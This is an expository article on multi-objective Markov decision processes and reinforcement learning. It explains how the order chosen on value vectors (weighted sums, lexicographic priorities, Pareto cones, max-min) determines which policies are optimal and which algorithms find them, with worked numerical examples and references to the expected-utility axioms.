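# Multi-objective Markov decision processes: how the order on value vectors determines the learning algorithm

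## Markov decision processes with vector rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. The model originated in operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take.

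A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) gives a separate reward for each objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) gives the example of a dam at the outlet of a lake. Its operators want hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding, but storing more water for irrigation makes a flood more likely. The value of each way of running the dam is therefore a vector of numbers, whereas an ordinary MDP would assign it a single number. Vectors have no single natural ranking, so the order an agent uses to compare them determines which policies are optimal and which algorithms can find them.

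### The model with one reward

In the notation of Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, a finite MDP is a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \mu, \gamma\rangle$, where:

- $S$ and $A$ are finite sets of states and actions;
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- $R(s,a,s')$ is the expected immediate reward for that move;
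- $\mu(s)$ is the probability that the process starts in $s$;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number at least 0 and below 1.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020) define it as a sequence of decision rules, one per time step, each of which assigns an action to every state. The policy is stationary if the same rule applies at every step, and non-stationary otherwise. These policies are deterministic. A stochastic policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, written $\pi(a\mid s)$ in the stationary case. In the widest class, the choice may depend on the whole history of states and actions. The number of deterministic stationary policies is finite, $|A|^{|S|}$, but every wider class is infinite if the agent has at least two actions.

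The discounted return is the sum of the rewards, each shrunk by a power of $\gamma$ according to how late it arrives: $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$ With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a stationary policy is the expected return from state $s$. Because the return is a sum, it splits into the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from then on, and taking expectations gives the Bellman equation:

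$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr).$$

Computing the right-hand side from current estimates of the values is a Bellman backup. Replacing the average over actions by a maximum gives the equation for the best attainable value:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr).$$

This step relies on the classical theorem that every discounted problem with a single additive reward has a deterministic, stationary policy that is optimal from every start state. The agent therefore doesn't need to randomize or remember its history, and it can choose its policy one state at a time without knowing where it will start.

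Q-learning finds such a policy when the agent does not know $T$ or $R$. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, having received reward $r$ and arrived in $s'$, it makes the correction

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1. In a finite problem the estimates converge to the true optimal values, provided that the agent goes on trying every action in every state and that $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. Most of the rule is addition and multiplication by a constant, which work as well on vectors as on numbers. The exception is the maximum over $a'$, which has no meaning for vectors until someone supplies an order.

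### Replacing the reward by a vector

An MOMDP is a tuple $\langle S, A, T, \mathbf{R}, \mu, \gamma\rangle$ with the same parts, except that $\mathbf{R}(s,a,s')$ is now a vector of $d \ge 2$ rewards. (The abbreviation also stands for "mixed-observability MDP", an unrelated model.) The value of a policy becomes a value vector, the expected discounted sum of reward vectors:

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Bigl(\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{r}_{k+1}\;\Big|\;\pi,\mu\Bigr).$$

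For a stationary policy there is also a vector $\mathbf{V}^\pi(s)$ for each start state, and averaging these with the weights $\mu(s)$ gives $\mathbf{V}^\pi$.

Evaluating a fixed policy is no harder than before. Let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, and let $r_i^\pi$ list the expected immediate reward on objective $i$ in each state. The Bellman equation for objective $i$ is $V_i^\pi = r_i^\pi + \gamma P^\pi V_i^\pi$, with the solution

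$$V_i^\pi = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} r_i^\pi .$$

The matrix is the same for every objective, so the calculation consists of $d$ ordinary policy evaluations side by side.

A process with two states and two actions, from Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, shows the arithmetic. Whatever the agent does, it stays where it is with probability one half and otherwise moves to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. In state $s_0$ the two actions pay $(1,5)$ and $(5,1)$, and in state $s_1$ they pay $(10,1)$ and $(5,2)$. Take the policy that tosses a fair coin in both states. Its average immediate reward is $(3,3)$ in $s_0$ and $(7.5,1.5)$ in $s_1$. On the first objective the Bellman equations are

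$$V_1(s_0) = 3 + 0.5\cdot\tfrac{V_1(s_0)+V_1(s_1)}{2},\qquad V_1(s_1) = 7.5 + 0.5\cdot\tfrac{V_1(s_0)+V_1(s_1)}{2},$$

which give 8.25 and 12.75. The same two equations with 3 and 1.5 in front give 5.25 and 3.75 on the second objective. The policy is therefore worth $(8.25, 5.25)$ from $s_0$ and $(12.75, 3.75)$ from $s_1$, and no number from one objective enters the calculation for the other.

### Two sources of incomparability

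Even with a single reward, two policies may not be comparable, because one may do better from one state and worse from another. Hayes and colleagues describe the scalar ordering of policies as complete, which is true at any one state. Roijers and colleagues are more careful and call the ordering partial when policies are compared across all states at once.

In a scalar problem, this kind of disagreement is harmless. If $\pi$ is better from some states and $\pi'$ from others, the agent can act in each state like whichever policy has the higher value there. The combined policy does at least as well as both from every state. Repeating this process leads to a policy that is best from every state, as in the classical theorem.

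With several objectives, two policies can be incomparable at a single state because one gives more power but less flood safety than the other. The repair, which chooses the policy with the higher value at that state, then fails because neither policy has the higher value.

The two sources of incomparability can also combine. Suppose the agent in the two-state process switches from the coin-tossing policy to one that takes the first action with probability 0.6 in $s_0$ and 0.9 in $s_1$. The value from $s_0$ rises from $(8.25, 5.25)$ to $(8.65, 5.65)$, a gain on both objectives. The value from $s_1$ goes from $(12.75, 3.75)$ to $(15.55, 3.35)$, a gain on the first objective but a loss on the second. Lu and colleagues show that no change to the coin-tossing policy improves both objectives from both states, although the policy can be improved on both from $s_0$ alone. They attribute the conflict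 to discounting, because a change of behaviour in $s_0$ has more effect on returns that start in $s_0$ than on returns that start in $s_1$. When every state can reach every other, the conflict weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Averaging values over a fixed start distribution $\mu$ gives each policy a single value vector, so policies no longer have to be compared state by state. One policy can still be better on one objective and worse on another. A scalar problem has a policy that is optimal for any $\mu$, but Roijers and colleagues warn that with vector rewards, the set of policies worth keeping can change with $\mu$.

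### The vocabulary of orders

A preorder is a relation $\succeq$, read "at least as good as", that is reflexive ($\mathbf{v} \succeq \mathbf{v}$) and transitive (if $\mathbf{u} \succeq \mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v} \succeq \mathbf{w}$, then $\mathbf{u} \succeq \mathbf{w}$). It is total if any two items can be compared, and partial otherwise. Ranking vectors by a weighted sum of their components gives a total preorder. Requiring one vector to be at least as good as another on every objective, the comparison behind Pareto dominance, gives a partial one. A preorder on value vectors also gives a preorder on policies, in which $\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi'$ when $\mathbf{V}^\pi \succeq \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$.

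Two items tie when each is at least as good as the other, and they are incomparable when neither is at least as good as the other. The literature does not always distinguish the two. Mandow and colleagues, for instance, use "indifference" for vectors of which neither dominates the other. The difference matters to an algorithm because ties are transitive and incomparability is not. Under the objective-by-objective comparison, $(2,2)$ is incomparable with $(0,3)$, and $(0,3)$ is incomparable with $(1,1)$, yet $(2,2)$ is better than $(1,1)$. An algorithm that treated incomparable vectors as interchangeable could replace $(2,2)$ with $(0,3)$ and then $(0,3)$ with $(1,1)$, which is worse than $(2,2)$ on both objectives.

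### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every value vector that some permitted policy attains. The agent can choose only among these vectors, so the set's shape matters whichever order is used to rank them. That shape depends on which policies the agent may use.

The feasible set is convex if the agent may use mixture policies. A mixture policy draws one of several policies at random at the start and follows it from then on, so its value vector is the weighted average of theirs. The feasible set therefore contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Convexity is less obvious for stationary stochastic policies, because averaging two policies state by state does not in general average their values. Lu and colleagues report that for more than a decade researchers thought the feasible set of these policies was irregular in shape. They prove that it is convex, and note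 that the result also follows from older work on constrained MDPs.

That older work rests on the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state:

$$x^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi,\mu).$$

Let $\mathbf{R}(s,a)$ be the expected reward vector for action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \sum_{s,a} x^\pi(s,a)\,\mathbf{R}(s,a),$$

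so the value vector is a linear function of the occupancy measure. The numbers $x(s,a)$ form the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when none of them is negative and, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} T(s',a',s)\,x(s',a').$$

The left side counts discounted visits to $s$. The right side counts the same visits according to whether the process starts in $s$ or arrives there from the previous state. Adding the equations over all states shows that the entries of $x$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) multiplies the measure by $1-\gamma$, which turns it into a probability distribution and leaves the geometry unchanged.

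Any solution $x$ gives a stationary policy $\pi(a\mid s) = x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$, with an arbitrary choice in states that the process never visits. For a fixed start distribution, every policy, including those with memory, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, a known result on which *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) relies. Randomised stationary policies are therefore enough to reach every point of the feasible set.

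The occupancy measures are defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities, and their fixed total keeps them bounded, so they form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic stationary policy. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this from the scalar theorem. For any corner, there is a linear function that is largest only at that corner. Using the function's coefficients as scalar rewards gives an MDP with a deterministic stationary optimal policy, and that policy's occupancy measure must be the corner because the corner is the only optimum.

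Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, go from occupancy measures to values by using the fact that a linear map sends a polytope to a polytope, and that every corner of the image comes from a corner of the original. The feasible set of value vectors is therefore also a convex polytope, and deterministic stationary policies attain all its corners. A deterministic policy's value vector can also lie in the interior. There can be a very large number of corners, as 20 states and 3 actions allow about 3.5 billion deterministic stationary policies. The occupancy equations describe the same set with 20 equations in 60 non-negative unknowns, which makes linear programming attractive.

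The occupancy measure can also be used to build a stationary policy that imitates a mixture policy. If the mixture picks $\pi_1$ with probability $b$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, the agent averages the two occupancy measures with those weights and divides as above. The policy that visits a state more often gets more influence there. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives the formula for two deterministic policies that differ in one state, when the objectives are long-run averages per step. If $\pi_1$ visits that state four times as often as $\pi_2$, the agent reproduces a fifty-fifty mixture by following $\pi_1$ there 80% of the time.

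The polytope result does not require discounting. Luo and Pappas prove the corresponding result for long-run averages, assuming that every stationary policy produces a chain with a single recurrent class, meaning one set of states in which the process eventually stays. For problems that end after a fixed number of steps, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that the set of value vectors is a convex polytope. Mifrani and Noll (2025) write such problems as linear programmes with a vector objective in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*.

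It depends on randomisation, which is not always acceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of clinical treatment, where choosing a patient's therapy by coin toss may be unethical. If only deterministic stationary policies are allowed, the feasible set shrinks to finitely many points.

### A one-state example

Roijers and colleagues adapt a very small MOMDP from White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). It has one state and three actions, and every action leads back to the same state. With the discount factor set at 0.9, a reward repeated for ever is worth ten times its size:

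| Action | Reward per step | Value of always taking it |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (3, 0) | (30, 0) |
| $a_2$ | (0, 3) | (0, 30) |
| $a_3$ | (1, 1) | (10, 10) |

The occupancy measure has three entries, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, which satisfy the single equation $x_1+x_2+x_3 = 1 + 0.9(x_1+x_2+x_3)$, so they sum to 10. The value vector is $(3x_1 + x_3,\ 3x_2 + x_3)$. As the division of occupancy among the actions varies, this vector ranges over the triangle with corners $(30,0)$, $(0,30)$ and $(10,10)$, which is the feasible set. The three constant policies are at the corners, but the constant policy for a fourth action with reward $(1.2, 1.2)$ would have value $(12,12)$, which lies inside the triangle.

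Different policies can share a point of the triangle. An agent that tosses a coin once and then always takes $a_1$ or always takes $a_2$, depending on the result, has the value vector $(15,15)$. So does an agent that tosses the coin again at every step. In a single run, the first agent's return is either $(30,0)$ or $(0,30)$, while the second agent's returns scatter around $(15,15)$, but comparing the agents' value vectors does not reveal this difference.

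The agent can also reach points inside the triangle without randomizing, provided that its policy may change over time. Any target point in the triangle is a weighted average of the three corners, and the largest weight is at least one third. Taking the action for that corner now uses up 0.1 of its weight. Dividing the remaining weights by 0.9 gives new weights that sum to one and describe the value still to be collected. Repeating this step forever produces a deterministic non-stationary policy whose value is exactly the target. The method requires a high enough discount factor. With a discount factor of one half, deterministic policies using the same three actions would leave holes in the triangle, and the points they could reach would form a fractal, the Sierpiński triangle. Mandow and colleagues use a similar process with two actions and a discount factor of one half to show that even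 one state can give infinitely many value vectors, none of which dominates another.

With only one state, the ranking of policies cannot vary from state to state, so the best point of the triangle depends only on the order on vectors.

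## Which orders allow optimisation one step at a time

Backward induction solves a decision problem by choosing what to do at the last step, using the resulting values to choose at the step before, and continuing back to the start. The method works only if improving the value of a later step can never make the value of an earlier one worse. Denardo (1966), in *Elements of sequential decision processes*, calls this the monotonicity assumption and proves that every problem satisfying it has a policy that is optimal from all states at once. An MDP with a single reward always satisfies the assumption, but whether an MDP with reward vectors does depends on how the vectors are ordered.

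### What a backup requires of an order

Suppose that $\mathbf{x} \succeq \mathbf{y}$ and the agent can change the value of one of the next states, which it reaches with probability $p$, from $\mathbf{y}$ to $\mathbf{x}$. If nothing else changes, the Bellman backup moves the value of the current state from $\mathbf{v}$ to $\mathbf{v} + \gamma p(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y})$. Monotonicity requires the new vector to be at least as good as $\mathbf{v}$.

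A general-purpose algorithm needs this to hold for every reward vector and every transition probability. Since a suitable choice of reward can make $\mathbf{v}$ any vector, the requirement becomes $\mathbf{v} + c\,\mathbf{z} \succeq \mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}$, for every $\mathbf{v}$ and every $c$ between 0 and $\gamma$. Adding $c\,\mathbf{z}$ repeatedly and using transitivity extends this to every positive $c$. Whether $\mathbf{x}$ is at least as good as $\mathbf{y}$ therefore depends only on the direction of $\mathbf{z}$.

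Let $C = \{\mathbf{z} : \mathbf{z} \succeq \mathbf{0}\}$ be the set of differences that count as improvements or ties. Then

$$\mathbf{x} \succeq \mathbf{y} \iff \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y} \in C.$$

The set $C$ contains the zero vector because the order is reflexive, and it contains every positive multiple of its members. It also contains the sum of any two members, because $\mathbf{z} \succeq \mathbf{0}$ and $\mathbf{z}' \succeq \mathbf{0}$ give $\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{z}' \succeq \mathbf{z}' \succeq \mathbf{0}$. Therefore $C$ is a convex cone.

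Conversely, every convex cone that contains the zero vector gives a preorder that survives backups. If the vector at each next state $s'$ improves by some $\mathbf{z}_{s'}$ in $C$, the current vector improves by $\gamma\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\mathbf{z}_{s'}$. This is a sum of positive multiples of members of $C$, so it belongs to $C$. The correspondence between cones and orders is standard in convex geometry. *Convexity from order* (Scott, 2026) gives a short proof that a relation unaffected by shifting and positive scaling is transitive exactly when its cone is convex. *Vector-valued robust stochastic control* (Cialenco and Kováčová, 2024) states that such a preorder also survives conditional expectation, which covers problems with infinitely many possible next states.

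An order outside this family can still work on a particular MDP, because the agent compares only the vectors that arise there, but it will fail on some other MDP. One such order is Lorenz dominance, which favours equal distributions. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) lists it among the refinements of Pareto dominance. Lorenz dominance sorts each vector's components from smallest to largest and compares the running totals. The vectors $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ tie, since both have running totals of 0 and 3. Adding a reward of $(1,0)$ to both gives $(4,0)$, with running totals of 0 and 4, and $(1,3)$, with running totals of 1 and 4, so the second vector is now better.

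### Weighted sums, priorities and partial orders

The order is total when, for every vector $\mathbf{z}$, the cone contains $\mathbf{z}$ or $-\mathbf{z}$. One such cone contains every vector and makes all policies tie. Leaving that case aside, suppose first that $C$ is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Take any vector outside $C$. The separation theorem for closed convex sets, which Khovanskii (2022), in *Total order compatible with addition on commutative semigroups*, proves in a few lines, supplies weights $\mathbf{w}$ such that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}$ is non-negative throughout $C$ and negative at the chosen vector. If $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} > 0$, then $-\mathbf{z}$ cannot be in $C$, so $\mathbf{z}$ must be. If $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} = 0$, then $\mathbf{z}$ is a limit of vectors with a positive weighted sum and belongs to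 $C$ because $C$ is closed. Therefore

$$\mathbf{x} \succeq \mathbf{y} \iff \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y}.$$

A total order with a closed cone ranks vectors by a weighted sum of their objective values. The weights are non-negative if increasing an objective never makes a vector worse.

If $C$ is total but not closed, there are still weights $\mathbf{w}$ for which $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}$ is non-negative throughout $C$, and $C$ contains every vector with a positive weighted sum. However, it contains only some of the vectors whose weighted sum is zero. All the vectors with zero weighted sum form a space with one dimension fewer, on which $C$ again gives a total order, so the same argument applies there. Repeating it gives a list of at most $d$ weighted sums that the agent compares in strict priority, which is a lexicographic order.

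Khovanskii proves the version in which no two different vectors tie. Any such order on a finite-dimensional space that respects addition and positive scaling is lexicographic in some coordinate system. The coordinates need not be the original objectives. In the one-state example, an agent could compare $v_1+v_2$ first and $v_1$ second. Every point on the triangle's edge from $(30,0)$ to $(0,30)$ has a sum of 30, so the agent uses $v_1$ to break the tie and picks $(30,0)$.

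Under the ordinary lexicographic order on two objectives, the cone of improvements is not closed. The difference $(1/n, -1)$ is an improvement for every $n$, because any gain on the first objective outweighs any loss on the second. As $n$ grows, the difference approaches $(0,-1)$, which is a loss.

All these total orders have a best point at a corner of the feasible polytope. The points that maximise the first weighted sum form a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or something of higher dimension. The next sum in the list selects a face of that face, and every face has at least one corner. Deterministic stationary policies attain all the corners, so for a fixed start distribution the agent doesn't need to randomise or remember its history.

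A partial order arises when, for some $\mathbf{z}$, the cone contains neither $\mathbf{z}$ nor $-\mathbf{z}$. The cone of vectors with no negative component gives the objective-by-objective comparison behind Pareto dominance. A larger cone can express limits on acceptable trade-offs. Suppose the agent knows only that neither objective deserves more than twice the weight of the other. Then $\mathbf{z}$ is in $C$ when

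$$2z_1 + z_2 \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad z_1 + 2z_2 \ge 0.$$

Under the objective-by-objective comparison, no two of the three constant policies in the one-state example are comparable. Under the larger cone, $(30,0)$ beats $(10,10)$, because the difference $(20,-10)$ gives 30 in the first inequality and 0 in the second. By symmetry, $(0,30)$ also beats $(10,10)$, but $(30,0)$ and $(0,30)$ remain incomparable. Any closed convex cone is the set of vectors that satisfy some collection of inequalities like these. So in a partial order with a closed cone, one vector is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on every weighted sum in some fixed set.

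### The four axioms of expected utility

Decision theorists arrived at nearly the same conditions by asking how a rational person ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write $pA + (1-p)B$ for the lottery that leads to lottery $A$ with probability $p$ and to lottery $B$ otherwise. In the version that Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use, the axioms are:

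- **Completeness.** For any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$.
- **Transitivity.** If $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq D$, then $A \succeq D$.
- **Independence.** For any $D$ and any $p$ above 0 and up to 1, $A \succeq B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)D \succeq pB + (1-p)D$.
- **Continuity.** If $A \succeq B \succeq D$, then for some $p$ between 0 and 1 the lottery $pA + (1-p)D$ ties with $B$.

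John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1947) proved that a ranking of lotteries over a finite set of outcomes satisfies all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the ranking orders lotteries by expected utility. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if the continuity axiom is dropped, each outcome has a vector of utilities and the ranking compares the expected vectors lexicographically. With $n$ outcomes, at most $n-1$ levels of priority are necessary. Infinitely many outcomes can require infinitely many levels. Shakerinava and colleagues leave out this case by stating the theorem with a finite number of levels. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1971) gives a simpler derivation and treats the finite-dimensional case separately.

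An order under which no benefit can offset a catastrophe violates continuity. Let $A$ be a good safe outcome, $B$ a mediocre safe outcome and $D$ the catastrophe. $A$ is better than $B$, but any lottery over $A$ and $D$ that gives $D$ a positive probability is worse than $B$, so no mixture of $A$ and $D$ ties with $B$.

Mixing policies averages their value vectors, so the axioms for lotteries can also be applied to value vectors. For an order on all value vectors, independence and transitivity give the convex cone $C$. Completeness means that $C$ and its mirror image $-C$ together cover the whole space. For a total order, continuity means that $C$ is closed. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then corresponds to the weighted sum, and Hausner's theorem to the list of weighted sums in strict priority. The order need not be defined on the whole space, because a lemma in *Aggregation for potentially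 infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) derives a convex cone from any preorder that satisfies independence on a convex set, such as the feasible set.

Independence is easier to defend for lotteries than for value vectors. The usual argument is that a coin lands on only one side, so what the other side would have brought should not affect the choice. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that few people's preferences over proportions of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy the axiom, since a drink that mixes ingredients is not a gamble between them. A value vector can describe either kind of mixture. In the one-state example, an agent can reach $(15,15)$ by tossing a coin once to choose between two extreme policies, or by following a deterministic sequence of actions that actually delivers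 15 of each objective. The coin argument applies only to the first policy, but an order on value vectors must treat the two alike.

Some theorists doubted the completeness axiom from the start. McCarthy and colleagues quote von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves, who found it "very dubious" that the axiom is an appropriate idealisation. They also quote Robert Aumann, who gave the first systematic theory without the axiom in 1962 and found it hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

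### What the algorithm does when an axiom fails

Each axiom simplifies the algorithm in a particular way, and giving it up has a particular cost.

| Axiom given up | Typical order that remains | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | One weighted sum | Ordinary backup on one number |
| Completeness | Agreement among several weighted sums | Backup on sets of vectors |
| Continuity | Several weighted sums in strict priority | Backup that filters actions by one sum after another |
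| Independence | A non-linear utility function | Linear programming, or a backup with memory |

**Completeness.** Without completeness, the agent has to store a set of vectors for each state. For each action, the backup takes one stored vector from each possible next state and combines them into a candidate. It does this for every possible selection, then discards any candidate that another candidate beats. Discarding is safe because the order comes from a cone, so replacing a beaten vector at a next state with the vector that beats it also improves the current state. The number of candidates can be large, however. An action with three possible next states, each with ten stored vectors, produces 1,000 candidates.

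*The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming with Returns in Partially Ordered Sets* (Henig, 1985) distinguishes a maximal return, which no other return beats, from a greatest return, which is at least as good as every other. Bellman's principle holds for maximal returns, but Henig argues that computing them takes significantly more effort than computing greatest ones. In the one-state example, every point on the edge from $(30,0)$ to $(0,30)$ is maximal under Pareto dominance. A greatest point would need at least 30 on both objectives, but no point in the triangle has that. For MDPs, *Vector-Valued Dynamic Programming* (Henig, 1983) had already shown that some stationary policy is maximal and that all maximal returns lie in the convex hull of the returns of stationary policies.

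Research on partial orders in dynamic programming goes back at least to *Dynamic Programming in Multiplicative Lattices* (Brown and Strauch, 1964), and some of it does not concern multiple objectives. *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2023) and *Dynamic Programming in Ordered Vector Space* (Stachurski and Peng, 2025) give general conditions under which the Bellman equation characterises optimal policies. These results concern a greatest value, as in scalar problems where one policy is best from all states, so sets are still needed when objectives conflict. Cialenco and Kováčová use sets for an agent that faces several losses and does not know which of several models is true. They define the value at each time as the set of all worst-case expected loss vectors that the agent can reach. A weak form of the Bellman recursion then holds for any cone order, and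 a stronger form holds under a further condition on the set of models.

Without completeness, the continuity axiom has to be reworded, because an option ranked between two others is usually not equivalent to any mixture of them. McCarthy and colleagues use a version in which a weak preference that holds along a sequence of mixtures also holds at its limit. If the space of lotteries has countable dimension, this axiom and independence imply that there is a set of utility functions such that $A \succeq B$ exactly when every function in the set ranks $A$ at least as high as $B$. They also show that the result fails in every space of uncountable dimension. Value vectors avoid this problem because the number of objectives is finite. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) drops both completeness and continuity. In that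 case, $A \succeq B$ exactly when every order in a set of lexicographic orders ranks $A$ at least as high as $B$, so an algorithm would need both sets and priorities.

**Continuity.** If the order is complete but not continuous, one vector per state is enough. At each state, the agent keeps the actions that are best on the first weighted sum, then the best of those on the second, and so on. In the one-state example, if the order compares $v_1 + v_2$ first and $v_1$ second, the best value vector is $(30,0)$. Taking each action once and continuing optimally gives $(30,0)$ for $a_1$, $(27,3)$ for $a_2$ and $(28,1)$ for $a_3$. The sums are 30, 30 and 29, so the agent drops $a_3$, then chooses $a_1$ over $a_2$ because its $v_1$ is higher.

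With an infinite horizon, a comparison that holds at every stage of an approximation can reverse in the limit, as it did for $(1/n,-1)$. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that discounted lexicographic problems still have a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every state.

**Transitivity.** Weng describes probabilistic dominance, a rule for comparing policies that is not transitive. One policy beats another if it is more likely to produce the better history. Suppose each of three policies has three equally likely returns: 2, 4 and 9 for A, 1, 6 and 8 for B, and 3, 5 and 7 for C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, so none of the three is best. The minimax theorem of game theory still guarantees a mixture policy that no other policy beats, and here it draws each of the three with probability one third.

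### Maximising the smaller component

Many plausible orders fail independence. One ranks value vectors by their smaller component, which protects whichever objective is doing worse. This order is complete, transitive and continuous. In the one-state example, it places $(10,10)$ above both $(30,0)$ and $(0,30)$. If independence held, replacing $(30,0)$ with $(10,10)$ in the equal mixture of the two extremes would improve the mixture, and then replacing $(0,30)$ with $(10,10)$ would improve it again. These replacements produce $(10,10)$, so the original mixture would have to be worse than $(10,10)$. But the original mixture equals $(15,15)$, which this order ranks higher.

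A backup that ranks actions this way converges to $(10,10)$, although $(15,15)$ is available. Starting from the estimate $(0,0)$, it compares $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,1)$ and chooses $a_3$, which has value $(1,1)$. In the next round it compares $(3.9, 0.9)$, $(0.9, 3.9)$ and $(1.9, 1.9)$ and chooses $a_3$ again, as it does in every later round.

Letting each backup randomise between actions would fix this example, but backward induction can still fail in others. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms, where it makes one choice and the process ends. There is no discounting. The left room offers $(10,0)$ or $(2,2)$, and the right room offers $(0,10)$ or $(2,2)$. In either room, $(2,2)$ has the larger minimum component, and randomising only lowers that minimum. Backward induction therefore chooses $(2,2)$ in both rooms, which is worth $(2,2)$ from the start. The best plan from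 the start is to choose $(10,0)$ in the left room and $(0,10)$ in the right room, which is worth $(5,5)$, even though the agent would prefer $(2,2)$ once it entered either room.

Linear programming avoids the conflict by choosing the whole policy at once. With the occupancy measure of the one-state example, the problem is to maximise $t$ subject to

$$3x_1 + x_3 \ge t,\qquad 3x_2 + x_3 \ge t,\qquad x_1+x_2+x_3 = 10,$$

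with no negative entries. The solution is $x_1 = x_2 = 5$, $x_3 = 0$ and $t = 15$. The corresponding stationary policy is the repeated coin toss between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and no deterministic stationary policy does as well. Constrained problems, which maximise one objective subject to limits on others, violate independence as well and have the same remedy.

When the goal is to maximise the smaller component of the return in each run, rather than the smaller component of the average return, the agent needs to remember the rewards it has collected. An agent that has collected $(3,0)$ should favour the second objective, and one that has collected $(0,3)$ should favour the first, even in the same state. If the state also records the rewards collected so far, the smaller component of the final return becomes an ordinary scalar reward at the end of the run, so backups work again, but on a much larger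 set of states.

### Preferences without numbers

Ordinal dynamic programming, which starts from a ranking without assuming numerical rewards, addresses how much independence backward induction needs. In *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, Mitten (1974) replaced the numerical objective with preference relations and gave conditions under which backward induction finds an optimal sequence of decisions. He imagined the method as a dialogue in which a computer presents alternatives at each stage and a person picks the best. Sobel (1975) extended the approach to infinite horizons. He showed that an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy is optimal, and that policy improvement, which repeatedly replaces a policy with a better one, still works.

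Mitten's conditions are easy to misapply. Edward Kao used Mitten's method for a travelling salesman problem with random travel times, but according to *Analysis of a Preference Order Traveling Salesman Problem*, his procedure relies on a short-sighted reading of the monotonicity condition and is only a heuristic. Carraway wrote in *Multicriteria Finite Dynamic Programming* that the conditions ensuring monotonicity for a general preference relation are fairly restrictive.

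Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) give the clearest answer so far in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*. They assume a single ranking of probability distributions over complete trajectories (the sequences of observations and actions from start to finish), whereas Mitten assumed separate preferences for each state. The next observation may depend on everything that has happened before. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a higher-ranked distribution.

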